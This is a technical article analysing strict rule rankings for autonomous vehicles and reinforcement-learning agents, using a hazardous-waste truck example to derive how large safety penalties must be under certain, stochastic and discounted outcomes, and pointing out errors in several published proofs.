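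The comparison probably overstates the new planner's advantage somewhat. Halder and colleagues ran the older method with their own sampling search, which discards every sample that breaks a fixed result, and this pairing may account for some of the failures. Also, 0.38 seconds is longer than the 0.2 seconds after which the simulated car replanned. The tests took place in simulation, and the team plans real-world trials.

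The choice of violation levels also matters when every option breaks a rule. In the CommonRoad tests, the collision rule had only one violation level, so a crash at walking pace and a crash at full speed counted as equal violations. The choice between them then depended on lower-priority rules, such as those on giving way to ambulances and keeping a distance. Halder and colleagues note that finer levels are possible. Censi and colleagues recommend measuring collisions by the kinetic energy that reaches human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash at least slows down.

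### Arguments about strict ranking

The main argument for prioritized safety is that some harms should not be traded against convenience. It has three premises:

1. Taking hazardous waste past people's homes is such a harm.
2. Detours and stray labels are only inconveniences.
3. Any finite weight permits the trade, because avoiding enough commercial entries would justify a residential one.

If all three premises hold, only a strict ranking works. The second premise is weak because prioritized safety puts every label outside the bad formula on the lower level, whatever it stands for. People work and shop in commercial zones, and a route through twenty of them may expose more people than a route through one residential street. The argument supports ranking harms above inconveniences, but not ranking harm to residents above the same harm to shoppers. A designer who accepts the argument should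 probably use R ∨ C as the bad formula. Both routes in the truck example then enter a bad region, so the case that the definition does not settle becomes the normal one.

Another argument concerns who has the authority to choose the ranking. A ranking determines who bears a harm, and neither the map nor the learning method can supply it. Whoever writes the formula for a strict ranking therefore makes a moral decision, and engineers have no special right to make it. The choice can matter a great deal, since putting fault first in the collision test led to a faster crash.

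A flat count of violations is also a ranking, because it treats homes and shops as equal, and someone has to answer for that choice too. Censi and colleagues want national and global regulation to set the priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate, with manufacturers filling in the rest. A rulebook suits this arrangement because a regulator can leave pairs of rules unranked. However, the planner needs a definite choice. Wongpiromsarn (2026) notes in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* that designers can always extend a rulebook to a complete ranking without contradicting it. There may be several such rankings, and the developer who picks one sets the priorities that the regulator left open.

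Agreement on priorities may also be hard to reach. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) cites preference data in which people disagree about the best way to drive. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, offers its rankings only as reference baselines because different driving situations call for different priorities.

The most practical objection to a strict ranking is that a tiny difference on a higher rule can override all the lower ones. Lower rules matter only when the higher ones tie, and measured quantities such as distance and speed almost never tie exactly. Halder and colleagues give the example of two trajectories with costs (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). The first ranks higher because its cost on the first rule is 0.001 lower, even though its cost on the second rule is fifty times higher.

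Their remedy is to sort costs into levels so that nearly equal costs tie. This weakens the ranking, since a trajectory that is slightly worse on the top rule can now win. Two almost identical costs can also fall on either side of a boundary and differ by a whole level. In their tests, finer levels brought the results closer to the strict ranking, but finer levels also bring back the sensitivity to small differences.

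To remedy this, Wongpiromsarn sets a threshold of acceptable risk for each rule and counts only the excess above it, max(risk − threshold, 0). Taking the rules in order of priority, the method keeps every remaining policy that meets the threshold or, if none does, only those with the lowest risk. Safety therefore takes priority until its threshold is met, and the lower-priority rules then decide among the policies that remain.

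In an example from Wongpiromsarn, a car drives at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If it keeps its speed, the chance of hitting someone who steps out is 0.001. If the designer accepts that risk, keeping speed is best because it breaks no other rule. Under a stricter risk limit, the car should brake hard or move one metre sideways, depending on how much lane deviation the designer accepts. The designer therefore has to choose the thresholds as well as the ranking of the rules.

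The objection takes a different form for the truck, since residential entries are whole numbers and two routes cannot differ by a thousandth of one. But crossing the corner of a residential zone for one step counts as a full entry, so a prioritized-safety truck will take any available detour to avoid it.

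## How large the penalties must be when outcomes are certain

A truck trained with penalties drives around a residential zone only if entering the zone loses more reward than the detour. The agent maximizes total reward and doesn't consult a ranked list of rules, so the designer has to choose penalties that give the highest total to the route that ranks best under the semantics. If every action has a certain result and later penalties are not discounted, simple arithmetic is enough to find these penalties.

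### The penalty hierarchy and the reward functions

Leahy and colleagues build all their penalties from R_step, the negative reward for an ordinary step, and η, a whole-number penalty multiplier. The last column of the table uses R_step = −0.1 and η = 20.

| Penalty | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | R_step | −0.1 |
| Bad pass-through | η × R_step | −2 |
| Worst pass-through | η² × R_step | −40 |
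| Bad termination | η² × R_step | −40 |
| Worst termination | η³ × R_step | −800 |

A pass-through penalty replaces the ordinary step penalty for that move. Two of the penalties, worst pass-through and bad termination, have the same size.

The agent learns one basic task at a time, such as T ("stop in a region labelled trash") or ¬R ("do not stop in or cross a residential zone"). The reward also depends on a target g, one of the labelled states. The agent learns how well it can do with each target, and later heads for the best one. A positive task p has one reward function and a negated task ¬p has another, which prioritized safety requires.

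| Event | Reward in task p | Reward in task ¬p |
|---|---|---|
| Run ends anywhere other than g | worst termination | worst termination |
| Run ends at g, and its label contains p | goal reward | bad termination |
| Run ends at g, and its label lacks p | bad termination | goal reward |
| Run continues, and the label contains p | bad pass-through, unless at g | worst pass-through |
| Run continues, and the label lacks p | bad pass-through, unless at g | bad pass-through, unless at g |
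| Any other move | ordinary step | ordinary step |

The goal reward can be any positive number. In the negated task, the goal reward and the bad termination penalty are swapped, and the penalty for crossing a region labelled p is η times the penalty for crossing any other region.

These conditions, which follow the printed formulas, mistakenly omit a check for whether the agent has entered a labelled region. An unlabelled road is not g and its label lacks p, so every step on it would incur a penalty of 2 instead of 0.1. In a positive task, the total penalty before the plant would then be 12 for Route 1, which takes six moves, and 28 for Route 2, which takes fourteen. The truck would take the shortest route, as it does under reachability-only semantics.

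The proofs use a different rule, in which each move that produces no label incurs the ordinary penalty and each undesired label the agent produces incurs a pass-through penalty. This must be the intended rule, so the calculations below follow it. It also settles the earlier doubt about deep zones, because after the agent enters a ten-cell zone, the other nine cells add a penalty of 0.1 each.

### The truck with η = 20

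The totals below exclude the goal reward, which is the same for both routes. The prioritized-safety column counts penalties for the residential zone the same way the task ¬R does.

| | Unlabelled steps | Undesired labels | Minimum violation | Prioritized safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 5 | R | −0.5 − 2 = −2.5 | −0.5 − 40 = −40.5 |
| Route 2 | 12 | C, Rec | −1.2 − 4 = −5.2 | −1.2 − 4 = −5.2 |

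The minimum-violation truck takes Route 1 and the prioritized-safety truck takes Route 2, as the definitions require. Making the residential zone on Route 1 ten cells deep adds 0.9 in penalties, which brings the minimum-violation total to −3.4. This is still better than −5.2, so the minimum-violation truck still takes Route 1.

### Why the ordering holds

Let c be the size of the step penalty, 0.1 in the example. Suppose a route to the right plant has u moves that produce no label, b undesired labels outside the bad formula and w labels inside it. Before the goal reward, the route costs

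c × (u + ηb + η²w).

Minimum violation has no bad formula, so w is 0 and b counts every undesired label. From each starting point, the preferred route is the shortest of those with the fewest undesired labels, and several routes may tie. Prioritized safety first excludes routes through bad regions. Let L be the number of moves before the goal on the longest preferred route from any start. If η is greater than L, the ordering follows in four steps, with all costs in multiples of c.

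1. **Fewer labels beat more labels.** A rival with one more undesired label pays η for it. In return it can save at most the u unlabelled moves of the preferred route, and u ≤ L < η.
2. **With equal labels, the shorter route wins,** because every further move costs 1.
3. **Under prioritized safety, avoiding bad regions comes first.** The preferred route costs at most ηL, even if every move on it produces an undesired label. A rival that enters a bad region pays at least η², which is more than ηL.
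4. **Delivering beats stopping elsewhere.** The preferred route costs at most ηL, while stopping at a wrong target costs η² and ending the run anywhere else costs η³. The goal reward widens the gap.

For the two routes in the example, L is at most 14. Fourteen moves incur at most 14 × 2 = 28 in penalties, less than the 40 for one residential entry or one wrong stop. The length of the rival route doesn't matter, since extra moves only add to its total penalty.

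Step 3 assumes that a route free of bad regions exists, and so does step 4 under prioritized safety. Without such a route, step 4 can fail.

### How large η has to be

A multiplier of 20 is enough for these two routes but not for every map. Suppose the truck can also use the 40-step bypass, a pure path that both semantics prefer. The bypass has a total penalty of 4.0, while Route 1 has only 2.5 under minimum violation. The minimum-violation truck would therefore drive through the residential zone instead of taking the bypass.

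At η = 35, both routes have a total penalty of 4.0 and the truck may take either. From η = 36 on, it takes the bypass. The tie comes at 35 because the bypass has 35 more unlabelled steps than Route 1. If only a one-cell zone separated the truck from the plant, the route through it would have no unlabelled steps, and the tie would come at η = 40. A designer who doesn't know what shortcuts exist therefore needs η to be greater than the full length of the preferred route, which here means at least 41.

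Leahy and colleagues describe η as the number of steps an agent may detour to avoid undesirable regions. More exactly, the agent accepts up to η − 1 extra unlabelled steps for each label it avoids, and at η it is indifferent between detouring and not.

The designer rarely knows the length of the longest preferred route, but setting η to the number of states is always safe when that number is finite. A preferred route never visits a state twice, because removing the loop would eliminate moves, and perhaps labels, without adding any. With n states, it reaches the goal in fewer than n moves, so η = n is large enough. On a ten-by-ten grid this gives η = 100, and with a step penalty of 0.1 the penalty for a residential entry is 1,000. The count must cover full states, so if the state records the truck's cargo as well as its location, each location counts once for every possible cargo.

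The paper's definition of η is less safe. For each pair of achievable task formulas and each single proposition q, Leahy and colleagues consider trips from a region satisfying one formula to a region satisfying the other. They find the shortest path that crosses as few q-regions as possible, do the same for regions without q, and take the longest result over all pairs of states. They then set η to the smallest whole number no smaller than any of these lengths. This definition has three problems.

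The definition uses "at least", but the explanation beside it requires a value "larger than the longest of all shortest paths". The smallest value the definition allows is the length of that longest path, at which a tie can occur. If the length includes the final move into the goal, this value leaves a margin of one step, but the paper does not make clear whether that move is included.

Considering one proposition at a time can also miss the route that matters. Suppose a map has only the labels T and H, and the truck needs a plant labelled {T, H}. One road has 7 steps and crosses a plant labelled T, another has 9 steps and crosses a plant labelled H, and a clean road has 41. A path that only has to avoid T-regions can cross the H plant, and a path that only has to avoid regions without T can cross the T plant. The same holds for H with the roles reversed, so the clean road's length never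 enters the definition. If all other trips are short, η is no more than 10. The road through the T plant then totals at most 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6, against 4.1 for the clean road, so the truck takes the impure path.

Finally, the definition measures only trips that start in a labelled region. The truck's depot is unlabelled, so a long detour that begins there may not affect η. Using the number of states instead avoids all three problems.

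### Errors in the printed proofs

Leahy and colleagues state that the reward function for positive tasks produces minimum-violation paths (Theorem 1) and that, together with the reward function for negated tasks, it produces prioritized-safety paths (Theorem 2). Both theorems hold with the corrected charging rule and η > L, as long as a suitable path exists, but the printed proofs need repairs.

The proof of Theorem 1 shows that a pure path's total is at least as high as that of a path with one bad label, but then concludes that it is always higher. The two totals can be equal when η equals the path length. The proof also omits a comparison that the theorem needs, between two impure paths with different numbers of labels. Step 1 above supplies it.

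The proof of Theorem 2 has an inequality the wrong way round. It considers a path that enters one negated region, and claims that

R_goal + η² × R_step ≥ R_goal + η × L × R_step,

because η is at least L. But R_step is negative, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. With η = 20, L = 14 and a step reward of −0.1, the printed line says that −40 is at least −28. If it were true, entering a residential zone would be at least as good as the worst alternative, which is the opposite of what the theorem needs. The sentence after the formula draws the correct conclusion, that the path through the negated region is worse. Replacing ≥ with ≤ repairs the proof, and with η > L the inequality is strict. The 2023 version by Leahy and colleagues, which calls the multiplier C_p, has the same reversed sign.

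The formula for the total reward also includes a penalty for never stopping, η⁴ × R_step (16,000 in the example), which appears in neither the list of penalties nor the reward functions. In theory it is unnecessary, because a truck that drives forever accumulates a penalty of 0.1 per step without limit. But training runs usually have a time limit. If a run could end after 300 steps without any termination penalty, the penalties for driving back and forth on an unlabelled road would add up to 30, less than the 40 for stopping at a wrong target. A designer should therefore treat running out of time as a termination and penalize it.

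### Why a finite multiplier exists

A weighted sum cannot reproduce every lexicographic order. Halder and colleagues point out that equivalent weights exist only under specific assumptions, such as linear objectives or rules that are either met or broken. If the first cost can take any real value, then for any fixed weight, two routes may differ on that cost by so little that the second cost outweighs the difference. This problem does not arise for the truck because labels come in whole numbers and the number of steps on a preferred route is limited.

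The same reasoning is familiar in operations research. *Dynamic Demand Management for Parcel Lockers* (2024) ranks two objectives that take only whole-number values. It divides the second by one more than its largest possible value, so that the second objective always contributes less than one unit of the first. For the truck with the bypass, this would mean minimizing

number of undesired labels + (number of unlabelled steps) / 41,

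which gives the same ranking as η = 41.

*Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) gives a bound for linear programs whose variables may be fractions but whose constraints and objectives have whole-number coefficients. Weights that are powers of N reproduce the lexicographic order if N is at least 3DS, where D is the largest absolute determinant of any square block of the constraint matrix and S is the largest sum of absolute coefficients in any objective. The proof uses the fact that checking finitely many directions is enough to tell whether a solution is optimal. Earlier bounds depended on the right-hand side of the constraints, whereas this one holds for every right-hand side, much as the number of states is a safe multiplier for every start and goal.

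Smaller weights often work too. In *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018), powers of 2 were enough on all test problems that the solver finished within its time limit. Leahy and colleagues also remark that a smaller η than their proofs require often suffices. However, these results don't guarantee that smaller weights will work on a new map. In the truck example, a multiplier of 20 works on the current map but stops working if a bypass is built.

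A small factor is always enough if each rule counts only once, however often the vehicle breaks it. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) proves that any factor above 2 then preserves the ranking, and uses 2.01. With three rules, satisfying the most important one earns 2.01³ ≈ 8.12, and satisfying the other two earns 4.04 + 2.01 = 6.05. The 2.07 difference leaves room for a small extra term that breaks ties by how comfortably the vehicle satisfies the rules. But entering a residential area once is then penalized as much as entering it five times. Leahy and colleagues count every entry, so their multiplier must grow with the length of the path.

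Their hierarchy is also steeper than necessary because it uses the same factor at every level. Suppose no preferred route has more than 40 unlabelled steps or more than three undesired labels. A label must then outweigh 40 steps, so it needs a weight of 41. A bad region must outweigh 40 steps and three labels, or 40 + 3 × 41 = 163, so a weight of 164 is enough. Their hierarchy with η = 41 would give the bad region a weight of 41² = 1,681.

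Such reductions matter because computers store numbers with limited precision. On a grid with 10,000 cells, using the number of states as η makes the penalty for a residential entry 10 million. Neural networks often use 32-bit numbers, which are spaced a whole unit apart at that size, so a single step's penalty of 0.1 is lost to rounding. The parcel-locker work warns that very small weights can cause numerical problems and recommends optimizing the objectives one after another in that case. Large penalties can also slow training.

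Work on safe reinforcement learning has reached similar bounds for tasks in which entering an unsafe state ends the run. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, calculate how large the penalty for unsafe states must be whatever the other rewards are. For deterministic tasks where the agent can reach a safe goal, their bound is

(highest reward − lowest reward) × D,

where D is the largest number of steps that any policy that eventually ends its run can take. In their example, each move costs 1 and reaching the safe goal costs 2 in total, while the unsafe state is closer. With a penalty of 1 the best policy ends in the unsafe state, and with any penalty above 2 it goes to the safe goal. As with η, the penalty must be strictly larger than the bound. D also cannot exceed the number of states, because a fixed policy that returned to a state in a deterministic task would loop forever.

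In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that some finite penalty is always sufficient for the deterministic systems they study, and that a larger one does not make the agent's behaviour less optimal. They add that designers often cannot compute the smallest sufficient penalty, but should probably stay close to it for numerical reasons. Their guarantee applies to states from which the agent can still avoid failure. For the truck, raising η above the required value is therefore harmless as long as some route avoids residential zones.

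### When every route enters a bad region

If no such route exists, the penalties still determine what the truck does, although the definition of prioritized safety does not cover this case. Leahy and colleagues do not work it out, so the figures below are derived from their formula.

Suppose roadworks close Route 2 just beyond its commercial zone. The only road still open to the plant has ten unlabelled steps and crosses two residential zones. The truck can also drive two unlabelled steps to the commercial zone and stop there. The goal reward is 2, and η is again 20.

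| Choice | Minimum violation | Prioritized safety |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver through two residential zones | 2 − 1 − 4 = −3 | 2 − 1 − 80 = −79 |
| Stop in the commercial zone | −0.2 − 40 = −40.2 | −0.2 − 40 = −40.2 |
| End the run at the depot | −800 | −800 |

The minimum-violation truck delivers its load. The prioritized-safety truck does better by stopping short, because entering a bad region carries the same penalty as stopping at a wrong target, and delivery requires two such entries. It doesn't stay at the depot, because the depot has no label and so cannot be a target, and ending the run there brings the worst termination penalty. Instead, it leaves its hazardous waste in a commercial zone, which a dispatcher would be unlikely to call refusing the task.

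Only a goal reward above 40.8 would make this truck deliver. With a single forced entry, the result depends on small differences. If Route 1 is the only open road, delivering scores 2 − 0.5 − 40 = −38.5, which is better than the −40.2 for stopping short, so the truck delivers. If Route 1 also crossed a commercial zone, the score for delivering would fall to −40.5 and the truck would stop short.

In this case a larger multiplier is no longer harmless. With two forced entries and a goal reward of 100, delivering scores 19 at η = 20, and the truck delivers. At η = 41, the penalty for each residential entry is 168.1. Delivering then scores 100 − 1 − 336.2 = −237.2 and stopping in the commercial zone scores −168.3, so the truck stops there. A designer who raises η to be sure it exceeds the length of the longest path can therefore change whether the truck delivers.

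The designer can fix this by deciding which outcome is worse and putting the two penalties on different levels. If the truck should deliver with as few residential entries as possible, the designer can raise the penalty for bad termination to η³ and the penalty for worst termination to η⁴. Even a route on which every move entered a bad region would then incur a total penalty of at most η²L, which is less than η³. If the truck should refuse, the designer can raise the penalty for entering a bad region to η³ and leave bad termination at η². At η = 20, the penalty is then 800 for one residential entry and 40 for stopping at a wrong target, so the truck refuses unless the goal reward is about 760 or more. To make it refuse by staying at the depot, the designer also has to label the depot so that it can be a target. The penalty for staying there is then 40, slightly less than the 40.2 for driving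 to the commercial zone.

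## Penalties when outcomes are uncertain or discounted

The calculations so far assume that the truck always ends up where it steers. In 2023, Leahy and colleagues wrote that this assumption "can easily be relaxed in practice". Their training method does run in a stochastic environment, but the same penalties no longer guarantee the ranking of routes, because a small chance of a large penalty can reduce the expected return by less than a single step does.

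### When actions can misfire

Suppose the road to the plant divides, and one branch crosses an icy bridge beside a residential zone. The bridge saves one step, which is worth 0.1, but the truck has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sliding into the zone. With η = 20, the prioritized-safety penalty for entering the zone is 40, so the expected penalty is 40/1,000 = 0.04. This is less than 0.1, so the truck takes the bridge. It takes the other branch only if the chance of sliding is above 0.1/40, or 1 in 400. The table shows how much risk the truck accepts in return for a certain gain.

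| Certain gain | Accepted chance of an ordinary undesired entry (penalty 2) | Accepted chance of a residential entry under prioritized safety (penalty 40) |
|---|---|---|
| One step saved (0.1) | below 1 in 20 | below 1 in 400 |
| Ten steps saved (1) | below 1 in 2 | below 1 in 40 |
| One commercial entry avoided (2) | – | below 1 in 20 |

The middle column also applies to residential entries under minimum violation, which penalizes them like any others.

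In the last row, the truck accepts a 4% chance of entering a residential zone to avoid one entry into a commercial zone, which contradicts the priority that prioritized safety gives to residential zones. Penalties at neighbouring levels of the hierarchy differ by a factor of η, so the agent accepts any chance below 1/η of a violation at one level to avoid a certain violation at the level below. A larger η lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero.

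The definitions also need to change, because they compare single runs, and in a stochastic environment one policy can produce many different runs. Under minimum violation, the run with the fewest labels may just reflect luck, so it makes more sense to prefer the policy with the lowest expected number of undesired labels. Under prioritized safety, if every road to the plant has an icy stretch beside someone's home, no policy can guarantee that the truck stays out of bad regions. The natural extension is to first minimize the risk of entering bad regions, then the expected number of other labels.

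### How large the penalty has to be

Take two policies, a cautious one and a bold one. The cautious policy has Δ fewer expected bad entries, and the bold policy earns G more from everything else, such as saved steps. If each bad entry has a penalty of P, the cautious policy has the higher expected return when PΔ > G, or

P > G / Δ.

To put safety first in every such comparison, the penalty P must exceed G/Δ, where G is the largest possible gain and Δ is the smallest difference in risk that should matter. When outcomes are certain, entries come in whole numbers, so Δ is at least 1 and P only has to exceed G. On the icy bridge, G is 0.1 and Δ is 0.001, so P must be above 100. If the truck slid only once in a million crossings, P would have to be above 100,000.

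The effect compounds when there are several levels. The earlier example had at most 40 unlabelled steps and three undesired labels, and weights of 41 steps for an ordinary label and 164 for a bad region were enough. If the truck can slip, and differences of 0.01 in the expected number of entries should matter, an ordinary label must outweigh 40/0.01 = 4,000 steps, so it gets a weight of 4,001. A bad region must then outweigh (40 + 3 × 4,001)/0.01 = 1,204,300 steps.

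For a fixed problem with finitely many states and actions, some finite penalty is large enough to make the agent put minimizing risk first. The agent can maximize its expected return with a policy that assigns one action to each state, and there are only finitely many such policies. Those that might drive forever accumulate unlimited step penalties, so they are never best. Among the rest, the largest gain in return is finite and the smallest nonzero difference in risk is greater than zero. Their ratio is therefore finite, and any penalty above it is large enough.

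No single penalty works for all problems. For any penalty P, there is a map with a bridge that saves one step and has a risk below 0.1/P. Counting the states helped when outcomes were certain, but it doesn't here, because two maps with the same states can have different chances of slipping. Even ordinary probabilities can combine into a tiny risk. If the truck reaches a residential zone only after ten slips in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, the risk is one in ten billion, and the penalty would have to exceed a billion to outweigh one step. An agent that learns by trial and error would probably never experience this accident in a million training trips, so the size of the penalty would make no difference.

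When actions vary continuously, there may also be no sufficient finite penalty. Suppose the truck can choose any distance d from a residential zone, loses 0.1 reward per unit of distance, and enters the zone with probability e⁻ᵈ. With a penalty P for entering, the truck minimizes 0.1d + Pe⁻ᵈ, which leaves a 0.1/P chance of entering. A larger penalty moves the truck farther away, but at any finite penalty it could still reduce the risk by moving farther.

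### Expected number or probability

Suppose a truck can take two roads to the plant. The first always crosses one residential zone. The second crosses none, except that half the time a diversion takes the truck through three.

| | Expected residential entries | Probability of any residential entry | Expected penalty at 40 per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First road | 1 | 100% | 40 |
| Second road | 1.5 | 50% | 60 |

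The first road has the lower expected number of violations, but the second has the lower probability of any violation. Because penalties add up, the trained truck takes the first road, other things being equal. Raising the penalty doesn't change this, since it increases the expected penalty on both roads in the same proportion.

The expected number of entries fits minimum violation, which counts entries, but it fits the upper level of prioritized safety less well. One residential entry is enough to stop a run from being a safety path, and further entries make no difference, so a designer who follows the definition would minimize the probability of any entry. The reward function of Leahy and colleagues therefore extends minimum violation naturally but changes what prioritized safety measures.

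The right measure again depends on the harm. The expected number of residential entries is a better guide if each entry exposes different households to fumes, but the probability of any entry is better if the operator would lose its licence after a single one. To train for that probability, the designer can apply the large penalty only to the first residential entry of a trip. The state must then record whether such an entry has already occurred, which doubles the number of states. After its first entry, the truck would have no more incentive to avoid homes than shops, which may be worse than the original problem.

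The two measures agree when a violation ends the run, because the number of violations is then either 0 or 1. Much of the theory of safety penalties assumes this, so its results apply directly only to violations that stop the trip, such as a crash. They don't apply directly to driving through a residential zone, because the truck still has to deliver its load afterward.

### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* contains a version of the condition P > G/Δ for tasks that end at the first violation. Nangue Tasse and colleagues call the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe whatever the task's other rewards the Minmax penalty. They bound it with two properties of the environment. The diameter D measures how long a run can take on average under a policy that eventually ends it. The controllability C is the smallest nonzero difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of ending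 in an unsafe state. A penalty is sufficient if it is larger than

(highest reward − lowest reward) × D / C.

The numerator is an upper limit on what an unsafe policy can gain elsewhere, and the controllability C is the smallest difference in risk between policies. If outcomes are certain, C is 1 and the formula reduces to the bound in the last section. With rewards between −0.1 and 2, a diameter of 50 and a controllability of 0.001, the formula gives 2.1 × 50/0.001 = 105,000. The comparison must exclude policies that choose actions at random, because they can make the difference in risk arbitrarily small by mixing a safe action with an increasingly rare unsafe one.

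According to the 2023 version, this bound is exact and any smaller penalty produces an unsafe policy. That can't be right in general, because a task whose ordinary rewards already favour the safe route needs no penalty. In a 2024 poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead give lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty and state that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does this efficiently for every environment.

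Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues avoid the estimation in their practical algorithm, which they published in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026. The agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty for unsafe transitions. If its estimates range from −5 to 2, the penalty is 7. The method works with any base learning algorithm and adds no settings for a designer to tune.

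The method does not divide by the controllability, so it has no guarantee when small differences in risk matter. With a penalty of 7, far below the 100 needed for the icy bridge, the truck would accept a risk of up to 1 in 70 to save a step. The penalty can grow during training, though, because the agent learns its values from rewards that already include earlier penalties.

This probably helped in the 2023 experiments. In a grid where the agent started next to lava, the chance of slipping ranged from 0 to 0.5. As slips became more frequent, the agent learned a larger penalty and switched from a short path to a longer, safer one. Its failure rate still rose with the chance of slipping, because no policy could remove the danger at the starting cell.

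They also tested the method in a harder version of a Safety Gym task, in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal among hazards. They compared it with ordinary training and with two algorithms that limit a separate cost, with the limit set to zero. The agent with the learned penalty failed much less than the other agents, which collided often, but it earned less reward. The task rewarded every movement towards the goal, so longer detours lowered the score, and the lower reward does not mean that the agent neglected the goal.

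The 2023 method gives every unsafe state the same penalty, even though breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. The researchers suggest scaling the penalty by severity, but their theorem would then guarantee nothing about the less serious violations. The theorem therefore covers only the upper level of prioritized safety, in tasks where entering an unsafe state ends the episode. It does not cover the count of ordinary labels at the lower level.

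### What discounting does to distant penalties

With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 120 steps away counts for 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.0021, of its full value. A penalty of 40 equals the penalty for 400 steps at 0.1 each if the truck incurs it immediately, but 120 steps away it counts for only 0.085, less than the penalty for one step now. The truck would therefore turn onto a road that leads to a residential zone to save one step, even when the outcome is certain.

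Discounting upsets the rankings of both semantics:

- **Minimum violation.** Two undesired entries thirty steps away have a total penalty of 2 × 2 × 0.95³⁰ = 0.86, while one immediate entry has a penalty of 2. The truck prefers the two later entries, so it no longer counts all entries alike.
- **Prioritized safety.** A residential entry sixty steps away has a penalty of 40 × 0.95⁶⁰ = 1.84. This is less than the 2 for an immediate commercial entry, so the truck accepts the residential entry.

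With η = 20, an outcome 59 steps away counts for less than an immediate outcome one level down in the hierarchy. With a discount factor of 0.99, this happens at 299 steps. A designer can compensate by raising the penalty, but it must grow exponentially with the distance.

The agent may still correct its choice later. Ten steps before the residential zone, the penalty of 40 is discounted to almost 24, and the truck will turn onto another road if it can. Discounting is most harmful when the early choice is irreversible, as on a one-way road.

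Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, looked for rewards that work in every environment, including stochastic ones, when the agent discounts. They consider tasks that end at a goal or an obstacle, and their rule is

obstacle reward < ordinary reward / (1 − γ) < goal reward.

The middle term is the total discounted reward for staying in ordinary states forever. With γ = 0.9 and an ordinary reward of −0.1, it is −1, so the obstacle reward must be below −1 and the goal reward above it. Under this rule, the optimal policy is never dominated, meaning that no other policy is at least as likely to have reached the goal and at most as likely to have hit an obstacle by every time step, and strictly better on either measure at some step.

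Ranking the three rewards in the right order does not guarantee this. In a small grid with lava, Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of rewards in which lava was worst and the goal best, and 90.5% of them led to dominated policies. For example, if the rewards are −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary step and 0 for the goal, wandering forever gives a discounted total of −9, so the agent has little reason to avoid the lava.

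The rule can hold in every environment because it is weaker than strict priority. A policy that reaches the goal quickly but often hits an obstacle may be undominated, and so may a slower, safer one. The rule doesn't rank them, whereas prioritized safety requires the safer one.

### Failures that can no longer be avoided

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a penalty for discounted tasks that accounts for irreversible choices. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet unsafe but every sequence of actions from it leads to an unsafe state, such as when a car is still some distance from a pedestrian but moving too fast to stop. The one-way road to the residential zone is also irrecoverable.

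Their main result assumes certain outcomes and a known limit H on the number of steps between an irrecoverable state and the violation. After a violation, the agent stays in the unsafe state and incurs a penalty of C at every step forever. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the best policy always takes safe actions when

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

The proof compares the best case for an unsafe action with the worst case for a safe one. An unsafe action can earn at most r_max at each step before the violation and −C at each step afterwards, while a safe action leads to a state from which the agent can earn at least r_min at each step forever. The inequality makes the safe total larger. However, the proof leaves out one time step. The unsafe action takes a step to reach the irrecoverable state, and the violation may follow H steps after that, so the exponent should be H + 1.

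Under the corrected formula, the required penalty grows quickly with H. Suppose rewards lie between −0.1 and 0 and γ is 0.95. A penalty of C on entering the unsafe state and at every step from then on is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) on entry. This single penalty must be above 3.5 if H is 10, 992 if H is 120, and 467,000 if H is 240.

The agent usually has to learn what its actions do, so Thomas and colleagues extended the result to imperfect predictions. Their model predicts a set of possible next states, and the agent assumes the worst one will occur. If the true next state is always in the set, and some action's worst-case value is at least that of earning r_min forever, then the action with the highest worst-case value is safe. Their practical algorithm instead averages over several learned models, because assuming the worst hampered exploration, so the guarantee does not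 apply to it.

The experiments used four simulated robots. A run ended when the hopper, ant or humanoid fell over, or when the cheetah's head touched the ground. The algorithm updated the penalty C as it observed new rewards, with γ = 0.99 and predictions H = 10 steps ahead. Its rewards were similar to or higher than those of four safe-learning methods that do not predict ahead, with a fraction of the violations. Larger hand-set values of C led to fewer violations and slower progress on the task. With these settings, 1/γᴴ is only about 1.1, so the experiments do not test the long delays for which the theory requires very large penalties.

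An appendix extends the bound to uncertain outcomes. It separates actions after which some policy keeps the risk of ever reaching an unsafe state below p from actions after which no policy does. An action of the second kind must lead to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. The main condition is then

C > [r_max(1 − qγᴴ) − (1 − p)r_min] / (qγᴴ − p).

The denominator is again a difference in risk, discounted because the violation may be H steps away. The formula makes sense only if the denominator is positive, so q must be larger than p. But Thomas and colleagues remark that q can be at most p, in which case no penalty would satisfy the condition. The bound is still useful when the two kinds of action differ clearly in risk. If some actions have a risk below 1% and all others lead to a violation within ten steps at least half the time, then with γ = 0.99 and rewards between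 0 and 1, a C of 1.24 is enough. If risks vary gradually from action to action, the bound does not apply. Thomas and colleagues left experiments with uncertain outcomes to future work.

*Safe Value Functions*, which appeared in its final form in 2023, reaches a similar result for deterministic systems in continuous as well as discrete time. Massiani and colleagues base it on the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A penalty is large enough if it makes leaving the kernel worse than staying in it. They assume that any run that has left the kernel fails within a time T. In continuous time, a single penalty on failure is then sufficient if it is larger than

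(Rτ − V) × exp(T/τ) − Rτ,

where τ is the time scale of the discounting, R is the highest reward rate outside the kernel, and V is the lowest value that the best safe policy has anywhere inside it. A small τ corresponds to a low discount factor.

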